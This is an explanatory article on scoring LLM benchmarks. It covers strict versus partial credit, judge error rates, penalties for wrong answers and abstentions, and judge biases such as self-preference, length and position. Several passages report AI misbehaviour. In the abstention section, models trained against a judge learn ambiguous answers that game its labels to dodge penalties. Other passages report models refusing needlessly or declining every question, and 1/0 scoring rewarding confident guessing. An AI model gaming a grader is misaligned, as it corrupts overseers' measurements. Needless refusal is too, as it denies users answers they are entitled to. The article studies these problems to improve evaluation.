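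False acceptances have much less effect on the strict score. Suppose the same judge wrongly accepts 10% of unmet criteria. An answer that misses one criterion passes only if the judge overlooks that miss and accepts the other 14, which happens about 7.5% of the time. An answer that misses two passes less than 1% of the time. If 20% of a model's answers are perfect and another 20% miss exactly one criterion, the reported strict score is about 16% rather than the true 20%. The reported share of criteria met stays close to the true share because the errors partly cancel. If the model meets 80% of the criteria, the judge reports 0.98 × 80% + 0.10 × 20%, or 80.4%.

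Jin and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by sending each criterion to their judge separately, three times, and taking the majority verdict. The original CL-bench judge gets all the criteria for a task in one prompt. If the three verdicts were independent, majority voting would cut a 2% error rate to 0.12% and the share of perfect answers that fail from 26% to about 2%. The real gain must be smaller, because a judge that misreads a criterion once will often misread it again.

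Repeating the whole procedure gave the same verdict on about 92% of the criteria and 97% of the tasks. Agreement was higher on tasks, even though errors can compound across criteria, because about nine in ten tasks fail, usually on several criteria, so one changed verdict rarely changes the result. Even two judges that each passed a random tenth of the tasks would agree on 82% of them.

High agreement can therefore hide a lot of uncertainty about the few answers that pass. In *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 93.2% of their verdicts, with a Cohen's κ of 0.724. If both judges were about equally strict, these figures imply that each passed roughly 14% of the answers, in line with the models' strict scores, and that they disagreed on nearly four in ten of the answers that at least one of them passed.

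Judge errors can cluster as well. Wong and colleagues checked 200 tables and found that their grading system, which combines a program with an LLM judge, agreed with people 98% of the time. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct cells at random, a perfect table of 1,000 cells would have practically no chance of passing. Some tables pass, so false rejections must be much rarer than 2% or concentrated in a few tables.

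### Steady progress that looks sudden

The pᵏ formula also figured in an older debate about "emergent abilities", a term researchers began using in 2022 for skills that small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. A sum with a five-digit answer is right only if all five digits are. If accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the strict score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump.

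"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" regraded the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct one. Scores that had jumped sharply with model size now rose smoothly. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics, multiple choice and exact match.

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper that popularized the term "emergent abilities", argued that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's training loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous measures. So the scoring rule explains some of the sudden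 jumps in performance, but probably not all of them. A tester who sees a strict score jump between model versions should check the share of criteria met before reporting a new ability.

### The case for strict scoring

A partly right answer can be useless. In one CL-bench task, the text is the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user wants to send hazardous material in gusting wind with a command that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, which doesn't exist. But the workflow it offered instead left out the mandatory airspace request, the drone and the destination. The answer met two of four criteria, so partial credit would give it half a point even though the operator couldn't use the workflow.

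Partial credit also rewards things that a model can do without reading the text. Chen, Yin and colleagues removed the teaching material from a small subset of their tasks. With the material, GPT-5.4 thinking solved 37.5% of these tasks and met 79.3% of the criteria. Without it, the model solved none of them but still met 41.4% of the criteria. A model that meets 40% of the criteria could therefore have learned nothing from the text. Strict scores without the text are much closer to zero, and in *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7% of the tasks without the context.

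In *scBench-Long* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data, a program checked the final result and a judge gave partial credit for the work. Of the 1,068 runs the program graded, 1,066 earned some partial credit, but only 125 got the right result. Runs with high partial scores were more likely to succeed, but more than half of the top-scoring tenth still failed.

Strict scores also depend less on how the author divides the criteria. One criterion in *CL-bench Life* requires the correct gold totals of all ten players in a game. Suppose an answer gets nine totals right and meets three other criteria. It then meets 3 of 4 criteria, or 75%. If each total were a separate criterion, it would meet 12 of 13, or 92%. The strict score is 0 in both cases.

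A study of school mathematics gives some support to the argument that a yes-or-no verdict is easier to judge consistently. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models graded 224 real exam answers to 14 problems, using a reference solution and a list of points for each step. When a second person regraded 50 answers, the two human scores matched exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more. The models matched the human score in only 26% to 38% of cases and were off by at least two points in 26% to 49%.

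The judges were often too generous towards wrong work that looked plausible. In one answer, the student made an algebra mistake at the start and then worked with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro noticed the mistake but gave 11 points, because the later steps followed logically from it. Mao and colleagues describe four such cases in detail:

| Problem | Expert's score out of 14 | Gemini 3 Pro's score | Full marks or nothing: expert | Full marks or nothing: Gemini |
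|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigonometric function | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequence | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 9 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence, another answer | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A strict rule would have removed the disagreement in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the triangle problem, it would have made the disagreement worse, because Gemini filled in the missing steps itself and judged the solution complete. These examples are hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how often each outcome occurs.

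The figures also exaggerate the problem for long-context tests, where models write the answers. On 224 solutions written by LLMs, Gemini matched the expert's score in 67.6% of cases, compared with 37.7% in the earlier figures, and was off by two or more points in 12.8%, compared with 28.7%. The other three judges also did better on these solutions, though DeepSeek-V3.2 was still off by two or more points in 43% of cases.

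### The case for partial credit

Partial credit separates near misses from complete failures, which helps developers improve a model. It can also show why an answer failed. CL-bench has criteria for both format and content, and 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a format error. A developer who sees only the strict score can't tell whether the model needs to get better at reading or at following formatting instructions.

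It also provides more information per question. With independent errors, one can calculate how much a strict score throws away. To detect the same small difference between two models, it needs

(1 − pᵏ) / (k × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p))

times as many questions as the share of criteria met.

| Chance that each part is right | Questions needed, 5 parts | Questions needed, 15 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1 times as many | 1.5 times as many |
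| 0.90 | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.80 | 1.6 times | 7.3 times |
| 0.50 | 6.2 times | about 2,200 times |

Partial credit has a very large advantage over all-or-nothing scoring when models are weak and the lists of criteria are long, because nearly every all-or-nothing score is then zero and two quite different models look the same. The advantage is small when models are strong and lists are short. It also shrinks when errors cluster in the same answers, because the criteria then largely repeat the same information.

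This calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, and the results from *RealMath-Eval* cast doubt on this for partial scores. However, those judges had to weigh the steps and choose a total score. A judge can instead answer a yes-or-no question for each criterion and let a program calculate the score. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues designed GAMUT around this idea, and cite earlier studies in which binary checklists made scores more consistent.

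In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found less reason for optimism. They compared several ways of using a judge on tests that experts had already graded. The simplest puts the whole grading scale in one prompt and asks for one score. They measured the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so 0.10 means the judge was off by a tenth of the scale on average.

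One alternative had an LLM split the grading scale into weighted criteria and sub-criteria. This increased the error for all five judges on both tests where the researchers tried it. On HarmBench, where the judge rates whether a model complied with a harmful request, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. But these results are a poor guide to long-context tests with facts to check, because the criteria were an LLM's interpretation of a general scale and the researchers fitted the weights to synthetic answers, which they suspect led to overfitting.

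Another method is much closer to what a long-context tester would do. For each of 48 biology answers, experts had listed 1 to 22 specific items it should contain. The judge checked one item per call, and a program added up the results.

| Judge | Error with one prompt | Error with one item per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
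| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Checking items separately helped the three smaller judge models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error, and only the improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large. On a second biology test, where AI agents had to order DNA, the single prompt was better with all five judges.

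Dev and colleagues conclude that the single prompt should be the default. That is reasonable advice for essays and other work graded on overall impression, but the evidence is weaker for factual questions because all five judges are older models that don't reason before they answer. The study also compares ways of producing a graded score, so it doesn't show whether a tester should give partial credit at all. It does show that splitting a grading task into pieces doesn't always make the grades more accurate, so a tester should check whether it helps on human-graded answers before paying for the extra calls.

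### What to publish

For questions with a single fact, all-or-nothing and partial-credit scoring give the same result, so one verdict is enough. For questions with several parts, the best choice is usually a short list of yes-or-no criteria. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a program calculates both the strict score and the share of criteria met from the same verdicts.

1. Choose the main score before running the test. The strict score is the better one if users would act on the answer without checking it. The share of criteria is better for comparing weak models or measuring gradual progress.
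2. Mark each criterion as required or optional, and count only the required ones in the strict score. Cutting a list from 15 criteria to 5 reduces the share of perfect answers that fail under the 2% judge from 26% to 10%.
3. Count wrong additions against the answer too, with either a criterion against contradictions or a penalty like the one in GAMUT.
4. Report both scores for a run without the long text. A share of 60% means little if the model gets 40% from the question alone.
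5. State the average and the range of the number of criteria, and whether the share is an average over questions or over all criteria. Without the number of criteria, nobody can compare strict scores from two tests.
6. State how many attempts the model had. In *WideSearch*, the o3 team's 5.1% becomes 9.5% if one perfect table in four attempts is enough.
7. Have a person read the answers that failed on exactly one criterion. With 15 criteria and a 2% rate of false rejections, about 86% of the perfect answers that fail do so on a single criterion, so most of the damage to the strict score is in this group.
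8. Release the verdict on every criterion, so that readers who prefer another rule or other weights can calculate the score themselves.

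## Scoring refusals and answers that say the text does not tell

Whether an abstention such as "I don't know" deserves credit depends on whether the text contains the answer. Suppose a novel explains why Madame Vidal sold her vineyard but never names the buyer. A model that declines to say why she sold it has missed something, but declining is the right answer to the question of who bought it. Plain 1/0 scoring rewards guessing when the text has the answer and constant refusal when it doesn't.

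### Why 1/0 scoring rewards guessing

Suppose the answer is in the text but the model isn't sure that it found it. If it answers, its expected score is the probability that it is right, and if it declines, it gets 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that declining is never the best choice under 1/0 scoring, because whatever a model believes, at least one plausible answer has some chance of being right.

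*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 on average, but a blind guess at an open question may earn practically nothing, which makes guessing no worse than declining but hardly better. In a long-context test, the model can usually use the text to narrow down the possible answers. If the question is who bought a vineyard, for example, only a limited number of characters in the novel could have done so.

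Two models might each know 70 of 100 answers. One declines the remaining 30 questions, while the other guesses and gets 3 right. The guesser has higher accuracy, 73% to 70%, although it also gave 27 false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a similar result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer from memory. On that test, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

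### Penalizing wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L and an abstention earns 0, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. For t = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a model that is 80% sure breaks even. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

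With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the guesser in the invented example falls from 73 points to 73 − 27 × 3 = −8, while the cautious model stays at 70.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, because a model can adjust to a penalty only if it is told about it. They asked four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without the rule. The table gives average scores per question.

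| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, told to guess | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude's accuracy rose by nine points when it was prompted to guess, so part of the gap between it and the other models came from reluctance to answer, not lack of knowledge. Testers who report plain accuracy should therefore prompt every model to guess.

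### Three retrieval products under a penalty of 4

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a 4-point penalty in a test of three commercial products that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. Each product got the same 1,000 documents and answered 1,000 questions three times. The documents turned out not to contain the answer to 18 of the questions. Any answer to those questions lost 4 points, even if it was factually correct, because the product must have taken it from the model's training. The prompts didn't mention the penalty.

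The fifth column of the table follows from the published counts.

| Product | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Score with penalty 4 | Declined although the documents had the answer (%) | Answered although they didn't (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8 | 0.2 | 0.793 | under 0.3 | 98.1 |
| OpenAI | 94.8 | 3.3 | 0.862 | about 2 | 22.2 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6 | 11.1 | 0.767 | 9.8 | 16.7 |

The penalty moved OpenAI's product ahead of Gemini's, although the difference just missed the study's threshold for significance. About two thirds of that lead comes from counting correct answers to the 18 unanswerable questions as wrong. Without that rule, OpenAI would still lead at a penalty of 4, but Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1. The rule makes sense for testing whether a product sticks to its documents, but evaluators should state it next to the score.

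Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, which came last at this penalty and overtook Gemini only at a penalty of 9. Only the other two products had an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, the difference between 98.1% and the other two rates is far too large to be chance, and accuracy alone would not have shown it. When they answered, the three products were almost equally reliable, at 97.0% to 98.0% correct.

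### Objections to penalties

One objection is that any penalty is arbitrary, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong detail about a novel. Kalai and colleagues reply that the choice of penalty matters less if the prompt states it, because the same model can then guess when the penalty is low and decline when it is high. They recommend testing at several penalties. But they concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is weak evidence of how a model behaves without one. The retrieval study measured that behavior, and both kinds of test are useful.

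Penalties also depend on models being well calibrated, and often they aren't. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the same pattern on two sets of very hard questions, where scores turned sharply negative as the penalty rose. A penalized score therefore mixes two abilities, finding the answer and recognizing when one hasn't found it. A tester who only wants to measure reading should score them separately.

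Penalties may also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On general knowledge questions, wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, but abstentions rose from 6.0% to 53.6% and correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. In one training setup, the model ended up declining every question. *KARL*'s own method rewards abstention only when none of the model's sampled answers is right, and it raised correct answers to 42.7%, with 16.7% wrong. The excessive abstention comes from a particular way of training, so it isn't a reason against penalties in a test, but it is a reason to check for needless refusals in any model that scores well under a penalty.

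For tests graded by an LLM judge, the most practical problem with penalizing wrong answers is that the penalty magnifies the judge's mistakes. With a penalty of 4, wrongly rejecting a correct answer changes its score from +1 to −4, a loss of five points instead of the one point lost without a penalty. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of those answers, the reported score falls by 9 percentage points instead of 1.8. Misreading abstentions as wrong answers also lowers the score substantially. Before their main run, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their program for recognizing abstentions was failing silently and would have counted every abstention as a wrong answer.

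### When the fact is absent, constant refusal scores 100%

Questions about absent facts create the opposite incentive. A model that always answers "not mentioned in the text" gets all of these questions right without reading anything. If a third of the questions are of this kind, the model scores 33% on the test.

The Balzac quizzes show how this can mislead. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's prompt against guessing included the words "Don't make it up" and told models to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer. They call the score on absent facts "faithfulness". The table gives GPT-5-mini's results in percent, averaged over all text lengths and at the model's full length of 272,000 tokens.

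| Question | All lengths, plain prompt | All lengths, "don't make it up" | Full length, plain prompt | Full length, "don't make it up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stated in the text (extraction) | 96.4 | 90.3 | 89 | 72 |
| Conclusion from stated facts | 95.8 | 92.1 | 88 | 68 |
| Fact absent (faithfulness) | 74.1 | 89.8 | 73 | 90 |

Whether the prompt was worth using depends on the length of the text, even if a fabricated answer and a missed one count the same. With ten questions of each kind per quiz, the prompt gained about 157 right answers on absent facts over the 100 quizzes and lost about 98 on the other questions. At full length, it gained 17 and lost 37. Faithfulness scores alone would not show this loss, because they improved at every length.

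The effect was more extreme in the quizzes that scattered facts through a full-length text. When most of the facts lay near the middle in a bell-shaped pattern, GPT-5-mini scored 60% on extraction and 80% on faithfulness with the plain prompt, but 0% and 100% with the prompt against guessing. Each of these scores is based on only ten questions. With another pattern concentrated in the middle, it scored 0% and 100% under both prompts, so the instruction can't fully explain the results.

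Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the lost answers to needless refusals. This is plausible because faithfulness was high in the same places where extraction failed, but their judge gave 0 to both refusals and wrong answers, so the scores can't confirm it. The plain prompt is also an imperfect baseline. It asked for the most logical answer that follows from the text and offered no way to decline, so its faithfulness score partly measures how often the model declined anyway.

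The loss isn't inevitable. With the same instruction, DeepSeek-v3.2-chat's faithfulness rose from 86.7% to 91.2% across all lengths, while its extraction fell by only 0.7 points. Gemini-2.5-flash and Claude-4.5-haiku hardly changed on either measure.

### Three labels instead of two

A judge that sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted keeps refusals separate from errors. The SimpleQA figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini come from this kind of grading. A tester can use the three counts to calculate accuracy or a score with any penalty, without grading the answers again. This isn't possible with only ones and zeros, because refusals can't be told apart from other answers with the same score.

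Later users of such questions often score responses in two steps. The retrieval study took its questions from SimpleQA Verified, a checked selection from the original set. A small model first classified each response as an attempt or an abstention, and three judges then graded only the attempts.

Gao and colleagues explain why one judge shouldn't assign all three labels, at least during training. Their models learned to write ambiguous responses that the judge would label correct if the right answer appeared somewhere and an abstention if it didn't, so they avoided the penalty for a wrong answer either way. To stop this, the researchers first use a program to label any response containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, and they send only the rest to the judge.

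They don't report how often this happened, and a model that was never trained against the judge should be less likely to do it. But ambiguous answers also occur without such training. In *RENDER*, one answer gave about 1300 followers and then added that the exact number couldn't be determined. String matching would count an ambiguous answer like "I don't know the exact day, but it was in May 1821" as an abstention, and it would miss an actual abstention like "the novel is silent on this" unless someone had listed that phrase.

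A better rule for a long-context test is to grade any specific answer as an attempt, whatever surrounds it:

| Answer to why Madame Vidal sold her vineyard | Label |
|---|---|
| "The text doesn't say." | Not attempted |
| "I'm not certain, but it was to pay her son's gambling debts." | Correct |
| "The text doesn't say, but perhaps it was for her daughter's dowry." | Incorrect |
| "She sold it, but I can't tell why." | Not attempted |

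Without this rule, the third answer would be a guess with no penalty for being wrong. The rule also counts a guess after "the text doesn't say" as an answer when the fact is absent from the text, which may be too harsh if the prompt asked for a best guess.

"I don't know" and "the text doesn't say" should also have separate labels. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) has its judge label each response "unanswerable", "abstain" or "answer", without considering whether the response is right. In a long-context test, "the text doesn't say" is a claim about the text, and it is false if the text contains the fact. Someone told that a contract has no termination clause may stop looking, but will probably check if told only that the model couldn't find one.

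Some questions are unclear rather than unanswerable, for example "What did her brother write?" when she has two brothers. For deliberately vague questions, the judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) counted a request for clarification as correct and any specific answer as wrong. It is better to rewrite a question that is vague by accident.

### Figures to report together

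No single score can show how well a model chooses when to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 4, the second model has the higher average score, 0.40 against 0.05. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the first model has the higher average, 0.045 against 0. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest.

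Zhang and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of questions answered, alongside risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, and compare models at equal coverage. This requires a confidence score for each answer. *I-CALM (2026)* offers a check that doesn't require equal coverage, in which the model is asked for its best guess after each abstention. The model was right to decline if most of the guesses are wrong, and too cautious if most are right. In a long-context test, this requires sending the long text again, but only for the questions the model declined.

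A useful results table would contain:

- **For questions the text answers:** the shares correct, incorrect and not attempted. Accuracy among attempted answers follows from these.
- **For questions it doesn't answer:** the share declined and the number of questions. With 100 such questions, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and with 18 it would be about fourteen.
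- **For any combined score:** the penalty, preferably with results for at least one other penalty, and the proportion of unanswerable questions.
- **For the prompt:** the exact wording about guessing and declining, and whether it stated the penalty.

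## Testing the judge for bias and inconsistency

A grading prompt defines what counts as correct, but the judge's verdict can still depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which model wrote the answer or how long the answer is. The verdict can also change when the same judge grades the same answer twice.

Researchers have mostly studied these problems in pairwise comparison, where a judge reads two answers and picks the better one, often without an answer key. The judge in a long-context test usually grades one answer against a key, which leaves less room for subjective judgment. Pairwise studies are therefore a good guide to what to test for, but their figures probably overstate the errors in a long-context score.

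### Answers from the judge's own family

Self-preference means that a judge gives answers from its own model family more credit than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers for being better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in every combination, for 9,312 pairwise judgments. A common statistic for self-preference mainly reflected how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. To separate self-preference from quality, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from that family favored them by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did.

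The effect may come partly from familiar wording. It shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues controlled for the probability each judge assigned to an answer's text, though they don't take this as proof that familiarity is the cause.

*User as Code* (Li, 2026) tests for self-preference on long conversations, using a judge that had the answer key. It compares seven ways of giving a model access to past conversations, including Li's own memory system, also called User as Code. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and graded all the answers, so Li had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade all 7,700 with the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers accepted on LoCoMo and the change in points on both tests.

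| System | Gemini judge, LoCoMo | Claude judge, LoCoMo | Change, LoCoMo | Change, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 79.8 | 77.5 | −2.3 | −0.4 |
| User as Code | 78.8 | 75.7 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| MemMachine | 72.7 | 68.2 | −4.5 | −0.8 |
| Hindsight | 69.7 | 65.3 | −4.4 | −0.4 |
| EverMemOS | 55.5 | 50.2 | −5.3 | −1.6 |
| A-MEM | 51.8 | 47.0 | −4.8 | −1.6 |
| Mem0 | 29.3 | 23.3 | −6.0 | −0.6 |

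Both judges ranked the systems in the same order on both tests. Gemini wrote every answer in the table, so the drop on LoCoMo could come from Gemini favoring its own answers or from Gemini grading all answers leniently. To separate these explanations, both judges have to grade answers from both model families. Here are two invented outcomes of such a test, again in percent.

| Judge | Gemini's answers | Claude's answers, outcome A | Claude's answers, outcome B |
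|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| Claude | 75 | 70 | 73 |

In outcome A, the Claude judge is 4 points stricter toward both models, so it is simply the stricter judge. In outcome B, it is 4 points stricter toward Gemini but only 1 point stricter toward its own family. The calculation is

self-preference = (79 − 75) − (74 − 73) = 3 points

This is the sum of both judges' self-preference. Human grades, or a third judge from another company, would show how much comes from each judge.

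A crossed test like this needs many answers. Li's two judges disagreed on 7% to 10% of the LoCoMo answers, depending on the system. At that rate, even 600 answers from each model leave a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

Li concludes that using Gemini as the judge didn't materially distort the comparison. That is reasonable for the seven memory systems, since any favor toward Gemini's wording would help them all, but it wouldn't hold for a comparison between models. Li also ran User as Code with GPT-5.4 in place of Gemini, and the Gemini judge accepted 80.8% of GPT-5.4's answers and 82.5% of Gemini's. Self-preference could have tilted this result, and the regrading didn't test for that because its 7,700 answers don't include GPT-5.4's. Any such bias matters little here because the gap is two answers out of 120.

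The results on LongMemEval suggest that self-preference is small when the answer key is clear. Switching judges changed no score by more than 1.6 points. Gemini could have favored its own answers by more than that only if Claude was otherwise the more lenient judge, which would have offset the difference.

*Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing, compares the score each of its four judges gave itself with the average from the other three. The differences range from −0.29 for Claude 4.5 Opus to +0.62 for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper attributes Gemini's high self-score to general leniency, because Gemini gave the top score to 19 of 23 models. This is plausible, but a judge that gives nearly every model the top score can't show itself extra favor, so the check can't rule out self-preference.

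Other comparisons of judges also find stable rankings but unstable scores. Liu (2026), in *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations*, tested a method that replaces old parts of a conversation with short keyword bookmarks, which the model can open as needed. Judges from four companies graded answers to 100 LoCoMo questions on a scale from 1 to 5. All four rated the bookmark method above two alternatives, but its lead over the second-best method ranged from 0.12 points under DeepSeek-v3.2 to 0.37 under Claude Haiku 4.5. The method's own score ranged from 1.84 to 2.23, a wider spread than its lead under any judge. A new method could therefore seem to beat an old one just because a different judge graded it.

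The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being tested. The tester should also check which models help produce the answers. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *Harness the Memory* (2026), GPT-4o-mini writes and manages the stored notes for several memory systems, then grades the answers based on those notes. When a test covers all the leading families, there may be no judge of similar strength from outside them. The tester can then use two judges from different families and publish both sets of scores, so that readers can see whether a ranking depends on the choice of judge.

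### Long and polished answers

Judges may give an answer extra credit for length or neat formatting. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges from four companies for these biases. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. When one of the two answers broke off early, the judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they weren't simply rewarding or punishing length. Formatting mattered more than length. Soumik's measure of style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

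*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning, all with expert judgments. The best combination of model and prompt was right only 67.4% of the time.

We can infer little from that figure about grading with a key, because in most of the tasks the judge chooses the better output. In one of the six datasets, however, the judge only has to decide whether the final answer in a chain of reasoning is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on that dataset.

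| Judge | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 89.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.9 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 | 82.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 79.8 |

The key helped every judge, but they still got 11% to 20% of the verdicts wrong. The judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study also had a key and were wrong on only 3.5% of answers. The two sets of questions differ, so length may not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues also count a missing verdict as an error, for example when a prompt is too long for the judge or the judge refuses to grade. A tester should count such failures separately, because they need a different fix from a misjudgment.

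Chen and colleagues also compared how accurately judges without an answer key graded outputs of different lengths. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer in three of the six datasets, including the one about correct final answers, but not in the other three. Harder questions may lead to longer outputs, so this doesn't show that length itself makes judges less accurate.

One of their examples does show how a long answer can mislead an LLM judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

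When a judge checks answers against a key and gives a yes-or-no verdict, padding could raise or lower the score. Suppose the key says that Madame Vidal sold her vineyard because of her son's gambling. A model answers that she sold it to pay for her daughter's dowry, then adds three accurate paragraphs about her son and his gambling. A generous judge may find the key's answer in those paragraphs and accept the response. If the model gives the right reason and adds the same paragraphs, a judge told to reject added information may fail it.

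To test whether length affects the verdict, the tester can take 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, have someone lengthen each with true background from the text, and give the judge both versions. The tester should count changed verdicts separately for correct and wrong answers, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average. A second set with the same words but added headings and bullet points would test the effect of formatting. If padding changes many verdicts, the simplest remedy is to have the tested model put its final answer on a separate line and to send the judge only that line.

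The judge has a harder task when it must also read the long text. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 100,000 labeled examples from medicine, law and academic reviewing. Strong judges struggled to find subtle reasoning errors in long contexts. The paper's own judge, trained to search the material over several turns, did better than judges that answered in one turn. If the key can't cover everything that matters, giving the judge a way to search the text is probably better than putting the whole text in its prompt.

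### The order of the answers

In pairwise comparison, the tester can swap the two answers and check whether the judge still prefers the same one. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the judges' preference reversed in 55.4% of pairs. A judge choosing at random would reverse in 50%, so the judges must have favored a position. For creative writing in LongJudgeBench, reversal rates ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

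Soumik reports a position bias of at most 0.04, which seems to contradict these figures. The judges were different, and the way of measuring bias may matter too. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first in half the pairs, and whichever comes second in the other half, has no average position bias, but its verdict changes every time the answers are swapped.

This bias mostly disappears when a judge grades one answer at a time, because there is no second answer to swap it with. But the key can still come before or after the answer, and the criteria can be listed in any order. The tester can reverse each ordering on a few hundred answers and count how many verdicts change.

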